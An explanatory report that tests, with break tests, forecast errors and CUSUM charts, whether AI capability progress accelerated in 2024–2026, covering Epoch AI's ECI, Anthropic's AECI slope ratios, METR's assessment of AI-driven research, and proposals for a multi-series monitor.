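Several groups have tested whether the pace of improvement in AI capability has changed, although the public records are short and irregular. Most of these tests found a structural break, but its estimated date, size and suggested cause vary between tests.

### Epoch AI's search for a break

In December 2025, Epoch AI tested the ECI frontier for a change in slope. Its data covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which had set a record. Epoch compared one straight line through those records with two lines that meet at a break date. It fitted the two lines by least squares for each of 5,000 candidate dates and kept the date with the smallest total squared error.

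Two lines with a break between them always fit the data at least as well as one line, so Epoch compared the models using AIC and BIC, which penalise extra parameters. Lower scores are better on both. Adding the second line reduced AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. The BIC difference implies that the data are 5.7 times as likely with a break as without one, so an analyst who had thought a break 20% likely would now think it 59% likely.

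To measure the uncertainty, Epoch resampled the data with replacement and repeated the analysis:

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Break date | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

Two trend lines fit better than one, as measured by BIC, in about 80% of 2,000 resampled frontiers. The speed-up is therefore fairly well supported, but its estimated date could be off by a year.

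A straight line fits the period before the break poorly. In Epoch's table, the frontier gained almost 15 points between December 2021 and March 2022, then only 8 in the nearly two years to Claude 3 Opus. The early scores are very uncertain, with a range of 82 to 110 for the first model on the frontier. Epoch reports that leaving out models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions.

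The estimated break also comes five months before the arrival of reasoning models, the usual explanation for it. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model in the table, on 12 September 2024, after the 90% interval for the break had ended. The estimate may be early because the two lines are required to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper slope, the lines would have to cross before the jump. With these slopes, a 3-point jump would move the crossing about five months earlier.

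Epoch's analysis appeared 20 months after the estimated break. Some of that delay arose because the ECI did not exist until 2025, not because of the statistics.

### Why a searched-for date needs a stricter limit

An analyst who tries thousands of break dates and keeps the best one is much more likely to find a false break than one who fixes the date in advance, although neighbouring dates give similar results and so don't count as separate tests. In 1993, Donald Andrews published thresholds for the largest statistic found in such a search. For a change in one coefficient, searching the middle 70% of a long record raises the 5% threshold from 3.8 to nearly 9.

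Epoch's figures allow a rough check of its break. The AIC values imply that fitting one line leaves 1.72 times as much squared error as fitting two lines. With 17 records and three fitted coefficients (an intercept and two slopes), the test statistic is 0.72 × 14, or about 10. If the break date were fixed in advance, the 5% limit would be 4.6, and steady progress would produce a value of 10 or more only 0.7% of the time. The limit is higher when the date is chosen from the data. Andrews's tables for that case do not cover a bend in a trend line, but applying the same reasoning to these 17 dates gives a limit of about 9 and a probability of about 4%.

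The break still passes the test at the 5% level, but narrowly. The calculation also assumes independent errors, whereas errors in a frontier series carry over from one record to the next. Allowing for that could easily make the break fail the test.

### Eight curves and four measures

Two lines may also fit the data better than one because progress is speeding up smoothly, with no break. Epoch AI did not compare its break with a smooth curve in December, but it did in April 2026, when it fitted eight curves to each of four capability measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built on WeirdML. The curves included a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

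Epoch used expanding-window validation to judge how well each curve forecast later data. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured the errors in the curve's predictions for the next six months. It then added one more observation, refitted the curves and repeated the process until it reached the end of the data. This is a harder test than fitting past data, because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly.

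Across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. The choice of fit greatly affects forecasts, since one candidate implies a steady pace from now on and another implies a singularity.

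Epoch checked the rankings by dropping single observations or blocks of data to see whether another curve would rank first. It also prepared the data in four ways, including one that used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the acceleration appeared in all four. The separate lines drew on knowledge of reasoning models that no forecaster had in June 2024, when the public had not yet seen one.

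A single straight line gave the best forecasts on WeirdML, and Epoch offers two possible explanations. Developers may have concentrated their recent reinforcement learning, which rewards models for successful answers, on work unlike WeirdML's tightly restricted tasks. In that case, measures of capability have diverged from one another. Alternatively, WeirdML's trend may contain a break that doesn't show because its early record is too short.

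The results don't show which explanation is right, because Epoch tested each measure separately. Finding a break in one series but not in another doesn't establish that the two differ. Suppose one index speeds up by 8 points a year and another by 3, each with a standard error of 3. Only the first change is significant, but the difference between them is 5 with a standard error of 4.2, which could easily be due to chance.

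Testing the two series together, for a break in the gap between the indices, could give a clearer answer. Both sets of scores come from the same models, so their errors are probably correlated. If the correlation is 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.9, and a difference of 5 becomes significant.

The three measures that accelerated also have much in common, since they mostly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers automatically in these fields, so developers can train models on them intensively. Epoch warns that AI progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

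### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic reports a similar test in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. It calculates its own version of the ECI, called AECI, from public and internal benchmarks. It then fits one line before a chosen model and another after it, and divides the second slope by the first. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, gave very different ratios for different break dates:

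| Break placed at | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Most of the difference comes from the length of the window. In the later card for Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos is 5.8 points above the old trend, or about five months of progress. That excess adds 35 points a year to the slope when spread over the 61 days between Opus 4.6 and Mythos, but only 16 when spread over the 134 days since Opus 4.5. A single high score thus produces either ratio, and the higher one is weak evidence of the pace of later models.

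Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and scored 1.0 point above the old trend, within the trend's normal error. It left the slope ratio unchanged because Anthropic fits the line only to models that set a record. An ordinary model released soon after a surprisingly good one therefore does not reverse the rise in slope that the good one caused. However, Opus 4.7 is only weak evidence against a lasting speed-up, because Mythos had little time to contribute to its development.

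According to Mowshowitz, later cards still reported a speed-up, which was 1.5× or more in the card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7× in a Haiku card. Repeating the test with each new card makes a false alarm more likely.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's investigation ran from August to October 2026 and used scores from Anthropic's public and unreleased models. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the main estimate of the acceleration, from AECI, is 1.9×, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

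That interval leaves out much of the uncertainty because it covers only one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1× to 2.9×. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4× when METR includes models from other developers. METR's overall judgement of a doubling therefore rests partly on evidence other than the AECI trend, and Anthropic redacted most of that other evidence.

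The unreleased models helped to answer one important question. Mowshowitz notes that the public scores alone could fit a single step up at Mythos, followed by progress at the old pace. A step and a steeper slope are hard to tell apart at first. Suppose the old pace was 15 points a year, and compare a one-off step of 6 points with a rise in pace to 29 points a year:

| Months after the break | Points above the old trend: step | Points above the old trend: faster pace |
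|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 6 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 6 | 9.3 |
| 12 | 6 | 14 |

At five months, a step and a rise in pace look almost the same, and an analyst would need several more months of models to tell them apart. The internal scores provide some of that later data. dprkay accepts that these scores rule out a step alone, and prefers a step combined with a smaller rise in pace.

The internal models may provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. Two of them share dates with public models, and dprkay thinks they are different versions of the same underlying models. Versions of one model share most of its strengths and weaknesses, so their errors are likely to be correlated.

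The analyses differ widely in how soon they reported a break:

| Analysis | Estimated or chosen break | Publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ECI | April 2024 | December 2025 | 20 months |
| METR, AECI | October 2025 | November 2026 | 13 months |
| Anthropic, break at Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | April 2026 | 4 months |
| Anthropic, break at Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | April 2026 | 2 months |

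The shortest delay is also the least reliable, because it depends on one later model. Nobody set an alarm limit in advance and then waited for a signal, so none of these delays is a run length in the control-chart sense.

### From a break to its cause

Anthropic attributed the gains behind the April bend in its trend to human researchers, not AI-driven research, but published no details. It also argued that AI had not made its staff productive enough to explain the bend. In an informal poll, staff estimated a productivity gain of about 4×, while Anthropic calculated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a gain of about 40×.

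Outsiders distrusted the poll for different reasons. Todd cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that the true productivity gain was about 1.6×, which would speed up progress by only about 1.2×. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the case in Anthropic's February risk report, which also relied on a staff survey. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also thought that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility of a substantial speed-up before AI could do the research unaided.

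By October, however, METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although it thought other factors had contributed to the gains in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. Some informal staff estimates of the productivity gain had reached 12×.

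Whether 12× is enough to double the pace depends on the analyst's model of research. Cotra (2026) works through one such model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Capability grows through more training compute and better methods. If each supplies half of normal progress and compute keeps its old pace, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total.
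2. Better methods require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour must speed up by the square of three, or nine times.
3. Easy ideas run out sooner when research moves faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour.

Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra gets a range of 4× to 9× before the third step and about 10× after it. The staff estimate of 12× is above Cotra's 10× but far below Anthropic's earlier figure of 40×, so the same survey answer could support AI as the cause under Cotra's model and count against it under Anthropic's.

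Comparing developers suggests a rival explanation. After METR's report, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) pointed out that OpenAI's models had roughly doubled their pace of improvement in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company seems to have had one break, and the industry frontier did not double its pace twice. Anthropic's break might therefore reflect the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had a year earlier. Nobody attributed OpenAI's break to AI agents, which were not yet good enough.

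The main explanations predict different patterns in other series:

| Possible cause | Training compute | Later models from the same developer | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unusually large training run | Jumps above its trend | Return to the old pace | No change |
| Late adoption of reasoning training | No unusual growth needed | Keep one new, faster pace | Sped up when they adopted it |
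| AI-driven research | No unusual growth needed | Stay fast and may keep speeding up | Speed up once they have similar AI tools |
| Training too closely to the benchmarks | No unusual growth needed | Gain on the index but not on outside tests | No change |

METR's findings count against the first row but don't clearly separate the second from the third, since both predict a lasting rise in pace without extra compute. The figure is lower, at 1.4×, when other developers are included. That fits a late catch-up by Anthropic, but it would also fit Anthropic having better internal AI tools than its competitors. METR's reasons for favouring AI as the explanation are redacted, so outsiders cannot weigh them against nostalgebraist's argument.

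The cause of faster progress matters because Anthropic's safety policy depends on it. Cotra describes a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and the increase is plausibly due to AI. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

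The statistical estimate can't settle the first condition either. If the uncertainty behind METR's interval for the AECI speed-up is roughly normal on a log scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio exceeds 2. Differences between methods of analysis add more uncertainty.

### Discoveries outside the benchmarks

Benchmark scores could accelerate without any comparable change in what AI achieves. METR's August 2026 note *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* therefore looked for changes in slope in public records of discoveries, with January 2026 as the suggested break date. AI agents collected and analysed the data, which METR then audited.

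Reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply:

| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Annual rate relative to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8× |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11× |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8× |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5× |

These changes are so large that they don't need a formal test, but their cause is less clear. AI received credit for 15 of the 36 cURL reports and for only 26 of Microsoft's. Companies may not have recorded AI's contribution, or fear of AI-assisted attacks may have led people to search harder without AI.

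METR judged that mathematics had accelerated somewhat by August, though it was harder to measure. Monthly submissions in combinatorics to the arXiv preprint server doubled between January and July, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. Lists of open problems measure value better but provide far fewer data points. Researchers solved 13 problems on a list maintained by the mathematician Ben Green between 2019 and 2025, and METR found three more solutions or partial solutions in 2026. At the old rate, the chance of three or more in that time would be about 11%, so this list alone gave only weak evidence of a break.

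Seven series on algorithms showed no clear acceleration. They included the strength of the chess engine Stockfish on fixed hardware, which had gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and the time needed to train a small language model. AI had contributed records to two of the seven. METR was puzzled that AI had not had a wider effect, given how well it had done on individual optimisation problems.

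METR offers four possible reasons for the differences between fields. People may have spent more on AI in some fields, some problems may suit AI better than others, companies may keep some discoveries secret, and some records may be too poor to reveal a change. Secrecy is especially plausible for AI training methods, and it would make public algorithm records lag behind progress inside the laboratories.

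One comparison in the note does track the relationship between two series. The security company VulnCheck found that newly reported vulnerabilities rose 45% in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months, while vulnerabilities known to be exploited rose 10%, so the ratio of exploited to reported vulnerabilities fell by about 24%. But attackers often start exploiting a flaw months after its disclosure, so the gap could be temporary. A monitor of these two series would have to compare exploitation with reports from several months earlier.

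### Reading several indicators together

Todd's spring 2026 essay comes closer to addressing whether AI indicators move together, because it considers several of them in turn, but it uses no combined statistic or alarm limit. Its strength is that Todd considers how each possible cause would affect the other indicators. For example, Todd took Mythos's high price as a sign of an unusually large training run.

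A break test on combined revenue could also report an acceleration when no company's growth rate has changed. Todd puts OpenAI's revenue growth at 3× to 4× a year and Anthropic's at 10×. Suppose OpenAI starts with 90% of their combined revenue and grows 3.5× every year, while Anthropic grows 10×. The total grows 4.2× in the first year, 5.1× in the second and 6.6× in the third. The ECI frontier has the same problem whenever a faster-improving developer takes the lead. Testing each developer separately avoids this, but leaves fewer readings in each series.

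None of these analyses tests compute, capability, cost and adoption jointly. Epoch and Anthropic test one capability series at a time, METR's discovery note compares charts by eye, and Todd combines the indicators by judgement. So a reader can't calculate from their conclusions how often steady progress would produce the same mix of results.

METR's check on training compute comes closest to testing whether two indicators still move together. METR examined whether the capability of Anthropic's models had risen faster than growth in compute would explain, which a cointegration residual between the two would also measure. Anthropic's detailed compute data remain confidential, so outsiders can't estimate the earlier relationship or how far capability has moved from it.

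## What happens when the methods are tried on published AI data?

Epoch AI publishes its tables, so readers can try the simpler methods on real data with a calculator. The three small calculations here compare the ECI with its own trend, with METR's time horizon and with training compute. They are illustrations, not published findings.

### The ECI and its own trend

Epoch AI fitted an ordinary straight line to the 13 reasoning models that had set an ECI record by 1 September 2026. The line is

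expected ECI = 137.30 + 0.03883 × days since 12 September 2024,

which amounts to 14.2 points a year. The squared residuals of the 13 records add up to 14.7. Dividing by 11, because the fit used up two of the 13 readings, gives a variance of 1.34 and a standard deviation of 1.16 points. A three-sigma chart of these records shows nothing unusual.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026). Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave it an ECI of 174. The expected score on the release date, 788 days after the start of the line, was 167.9, so Fable 5.2 was 6.1 points above the line.

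The standard error of a forecast is larger than the scatter around the line, because the line itself is uncertain and becomes more so with distance from the data:

standard error = s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)²/Sₜₜ).

Here s is the residual standard deviation, n is the number of records (13), t is the forecast day, t̄ is the records' mean day (day 359) and Sₜₜ is the sum of their squared distances from that mean (about 452,000). For Fable 5.2 the formula gives 1.16 × √(1 + 0.08 + 0.41), or 1.41 points. The new score is 4.3 standard errors above the forecast. With 11 degrees of freedom, chance would produce a miss that large about once in 800 forecasts.

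The score looks much less surprising against Epoch AI's own forecast. An ordinary 90% interval for that date runs from 165.4 to 170.4, while Epoch's runs from 164.4 to 173.9. The score of 174 is just above Epoch's interval, but Epoch rounded it to a whole number, so the unrounded value could be inside.

The two intervals differ because Epoch's resampling also allows for errors in the index. Scores become less certain the further they are above 150, the upper of the scale's two fixed points. The 90% interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which scores 149.6, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, which scores 162.5. An error that stretches the top of the scale would raise the scores of all the newest models together, which the ordinary forecast doesn't account for.

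### Did the index change in between?

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes such revisions as slight, but those in 2026 were larger. The June scores come from ProPakistani, the mid-September scores from Lee, and the October score for Claude Fable 5.1 from Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The November score for GPT-6 Astra comes from the same newsletter as the score for Fable 5.2.

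| Model | Earlier score | Later score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 160 (June) | 161.7 (1 September) | +1.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 (June) | 162.5 (1 September) | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 (1 September) | 162 (mid-September) | +0.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 (mid-September) | 166 (October) | +2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 (mid-September) | 169 (November) | +3 |

Rounding could explain up to one point of some of these changes, but all five are increases. Adding GPT-5.6 Sol's rise to either of the last two suggests that top scores rose by 3 or 4 points after Epoch drew its line. Without that rise, Fable 5.2 might have scored 170 or 171 on the September scale, which is 1.5 to 2.2 standard errors above the line instead of 4.3. This correction is rough because new test results for particular models may have caused some of the increases.

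Epoch has also switched the index to a Bayesian model with better-justified uncertainty estimates (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The September line still used the older resampling, so the switch may have contributed to the later revisions.

Comparing two scores from the same release avoids most of this problem. In November, Fable 5.2 was 5 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which had come out 67 days earlier. The trend predicts a gain of 2.6 points in that time. The extra 2.4 points are about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the difference between two records (1.16 × √2, or 1.64), so the gap isn't unusual.

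Revising a score can change a chart's result even when the model stays the same. The line predicted a score of 165.3 for 3 September, when GPT-6 Astra came out. The model's first score, 166, was 0.5 standard errors above the prediction. Its revised score, 169, is 2.7 standard errors above it, which would put it outside an ordinary 90% interval.

GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 when Hong reported on both models in mid-November, so it was also about 6 points above the September line. A second high score from another developer makes it less likely that Fable 5.2's score was a fluke. But it doesn't help rule out the possibility that the scale was re-estimated, which would have raised both scores.

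### A chart that could have signalled

Epoch fitted its line to these 13 records, so they can't be used to test it. A fairer test is to calibrate on the first eight, which end with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and monitor the other five. The first eight give a slope of 12.6 points a year and, by coincidence, the same residual standard deviation of 1.16. The last column below is a CUSUM of the forecast errors with an allowance of 0.5.

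| Record | Forecast | Actual | Error (standard errors) | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 153.9 | 155.1 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.8 | 156.2 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 156.8 | 158.6 | 1.17 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 158.5 | 161.7 | 2.02 | 2.34 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 160.1 | 162.5 | 1.40 | 3.24 |

All five records beat their forecasts, but the total is still below the usual threshold of 5 in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra's first score takes it to 4.3, and Fable 5.2 then takes it to 8.0, so the chart signals in November. With GPT-6 Astra's revised score, the total reaches 5.9 and the chart signals at that model instead. (Both versions leave out other models that may have set records in the autumn.)

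Both alarms are weaker than they look. The slope estimated from eight records has a standard error of 1.1 points a year, and any error in it accumulates in the CUSUM with each record. The slope from all 13 records is 1.5 points a year higher, a difference well within the range expected from a sample of eight.

The results also depend on which index is charted. GPT-6 Astra set a record on the ECI, but Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) scored it level with GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points below Fable 5.1 on a different index. A chart of that index would have shown no new record. Within the ECI, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics, while Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164.

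Scores near the top of a benchmark add to the uncertainty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark. By the ECI's formula, going from 98% to 99.9% on a single benchmark with a slope of 0.21 takes 14 points of capability, or about a year of progress. A few badly written questions could easily hide or create that 1.9-percentage-point difference in scores.

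### The ECI and the time horizon

Two measures of capability ought to move together, so this pair is an easy case for the methods. At the ECI's launch, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI published both measures in December 2025, and seven well-known models from those tables give the regression

log₂(time horizon in minutes) = 5.53 + 0.195 × (ECI − 139.9).

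Because the logarithm is base 2, the slope of 0.195 means one doubling for every 5.1 points. The last column gives the width of METR's interval for each model, in doublings.

| Model | ECI | Horizon (minutes) | Predicted | Residual (doublings) | METR's interval (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125.8 | 5.4 | 6.9 | −0.36 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 18.7 | 12.1 | +0.62 | 1.9 |
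| o1-preview | 135.2 | 22.2 | 24.6 | −0.15 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.6 | 56.1 | 58.3 | −0.06 | 1.7 |
| o3 | 146.8 | 91.3 | 117 | −0.35 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 137 | 181 | −0.40 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 289 | 179 | +0.69 | 3.5 |

The fit looks good. The largest residual is 0.7 doublings, for Claude Opus 4.5, and METR's interval for that model runs from 1.8 to 20 hours. All seven predictions fall within METR's intervals, so measurement error alone could explain the scatter.

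The regression fits well but would be an insensitive monitor. Its residual standard deviation is 0.51 doublings, with only five degrees of freedom. For a new model with an ECI of 155, it predicts a horizon of 5.9 hours, and a 5% test would accept anything from 1.9 to 18 hours. The two measures could therefore diverge by a factor of three, about seven months of progress at the recent pace in METR's data, without triggering an alarm.

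The fit also gives little evidence that the ECI and the time horizon are linked beyond their shared trend over time. The ECI explains 94.3% of the variation in the log time horizon, but the release date alone explains 94.9%. When the regression includes both, the slope on the ECI falls from 0.195 (standard error 0.021) to 0.096 (standard error 0.047). With four degrees of freedom left, the smaller slope is not significantly different from zero. The invented 14-quarter series had the same weakness, and the real data have half as many readings.

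The choice of models also makes the result look better than it is. The June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ECI of 146.2. The line predicts a horizon of 108 minutes for that score, but METR measured 39 minutes, with an interval of 19 to 70. The residual is −1.5 doublings, or 2.6 standard errors, which is just enough for a 5% test to signal. But GPT-5, released two months later, was close to the line. Most likely, Gemini 2.5 Pro was weaker on METR's software tasks than on the ECI's wider mix of benchmarks. An analyst who treated each new model as the next reading of one process would have mistaken a difference between developers for a divergence between indicators.

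Epoch's December search for a break also covered the log time horizon. Epoch found that its growth sped up by 40% in October 2024, while the ECI's growth sped up by about 90% in April 2024. If each doubling of the time horizon always took the same number of ECI points, both would have sped up by the same proportion. The difference is weak evidence that the number of points per doubling changed, because Epoch's wide interval for the ECI's speed-up includes 40%.

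### Training compute and the ECI

The same December tables include training compute for some models. These five have an estimate that Epoch did not infer from the model's own benchmark scores:

| Model | Estimated compute (10²⁵ calculations) | ECI | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 | 125.8 | Rough public information; 90% interval 0.8 to 4.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.7 | 130.0 | A remark by Anthropic's chief executive about training cost, with assumed chip prices |
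| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 | 141.6 | A separate spreadsheet |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 | 150.0 | A separate document; interval 2 to 20 |
| Grok 4 | 50 | 147.4 | The estimate for Grok 3, scaled up for extra reinforcement learning |

GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 with about three times as much compute. Grok 4 used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored 2.6 points lower.

A regression of the ECI on log compute gives a slope of 13.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of 7.9, and explains half of the variation in the ECI. The residual standard deviation is 8.7 points, so even if the analyst knew the true line, three-sigma limits would be 26 points from it, more than the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The chart might not signal even if capability stopped improving for more than a year and a half while compute kept growing.

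The slope also depends almost entirely on one model, Grok 4. Without it, the slope is 50 points for each tenfold increase, nearly four times as steep. With so few readings, one developer's unusual training run determines what counts as the normal relationship.

Errors in the compute estimates explain only part of this. If the intervals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are both 90% intervals with independent errors, GPT-5 could have used from 0.8 to 13 times as much compute as GPT-4. At the top of that range, the 24-point gain would look much more ordinary. But no plausible error would put GPT-5's compute above Grok 4's, because Epoch's low-end estimate for Grok 4 works out to about 39 × 10²⁵ calculations, almost twice the top of GPT-5's interval.

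The more important reason is that developers changed how they train models. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, had an ECI of 139 with about a fifth of GPT-4's compute. Among the five models in the table, release date alone explains 89% of the variation in ECI. Once the regression includes the date, a tenfold increase in compute adds only 2.9 points, with a standard error of 5.7. Compute may still matter, but better methods and more compute arrived together, at companies that train models differently, and five models are too few to separate their effects.

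A larger sample would be hard to assemble from the same source. Of the 33 models in Epoch's time-horizon table, 15 have a direct compute estimate, and many of those are smaller or older models. For another five, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, Epoch estimated compute from benchmark scores, so using them to test whether compute predicts capability would be circular. The remaining 13, including o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, have no compute estimate.

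Comparing successive models from one developer would reduce the scatter, and so would using monthly totals of each company's compute use. Companies have both kinds of data but publish very little of either.

### What a four-series monitor would need

An analyst who wanted to monitor compute, capability, cost and adoption together would have to complete ten steps. Current public data are enough for some of them:

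| Step | Possible with current data? |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose one series of each kind and fix its definition | Partly; no regular series tracks the price customers pay for a given level of performance |
| 2. Take logs of compute and price, leave the ECI as it is, and use the log of the odds for a share of users | Yes |
| 3. Save every release of every series | Yes from now on; past releases are incomplete |
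| 4. Put the series on one quarterly calendar without interpolating | Partly; capability and training compute arrive irregularly |
| 5. Choose a calibration period with no known break | No; only eight quarters are available since reasoning models arrived |
| 6. Estimate the normal scatter, correlations and long-run relationships | No |
| 7. Set alarm limits by simulation for a chosen false-alarm rate | No; the simulation needs the results of step 6 |
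| 8. Run a T² chart for sudden breaks and a MEWMA for slow ones | Only as a trial run |
| 9. Trace an alarm to a series or a pair of series | Partly; much of the evidence is confidential |
| 10. Follow a response rule written in advance | Yes |

The first step, choosing which series to track, can decide the result. GPT-6 Astra's list price per token (the unit of text that developers charge for) was 2.5 times GPT-5.6 Sol's, but Astra used a third as many tokens in coding tests by Artificial Analysis, so a task cost about the same. A series of token prices would therefore show a sharp break in September 2026 that would not appear in a series of task costs. The choice also matters for adoption. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily AI use has more than doubled. But the share of people using AI daily, the share of firms using it and the revenue it earns can all grow at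 different rates.

The fifth and sixth steps are the main obstacle. With four series, an analyst has to estimate four means, four variances and six correlations from eight quarters of data, which makes 14 quantities even before any long-run relationship. An analyst who collected 30 quarters of data, starting with the last quarter of 2024, would finish calibrating in early 2032 if there were no break before then, but the compute and ECI figures suggest there would be one.

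A smaller monitor is more realistic in the meantime. It could track two series that have an independent reason to move together, such as one developer's revenue and its compute spending. Or it could track the gap between two capability indices that cover the same models, which requires no estimate of compute and provides a new reading with every release. Neither option would cover all four kinds of indicator, but each would have fewer quantities to estimate.

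The response rule costs nothing and the analyst can write it today. For the ECI, it might say that a new record more than three standard errors from the trend counts as an alarm, and that the analyst then makes four checks in a fixed order:

1. Put the new score and the trend on the same release of the index, and recalculate.
2. Remove the newest model and see whether the earlier ones still show a departure.
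3. Look for the same change in a second index built from different benchmarks.
4. Check whether anyone changed a definition, a test condition or a price list.

If the alarm passes every check, the analyst changes the forecast by an amount that the rule also states in advance. If it fails a check, the forecast stays the same until the next record. The order of the checks matters because the first takes the least work and, for Fable 5.2, probably decides the outcome. The model is 4.3 standard errors above the September line, but at most 2.2 after the rough correction for revisions, which is below the limit.
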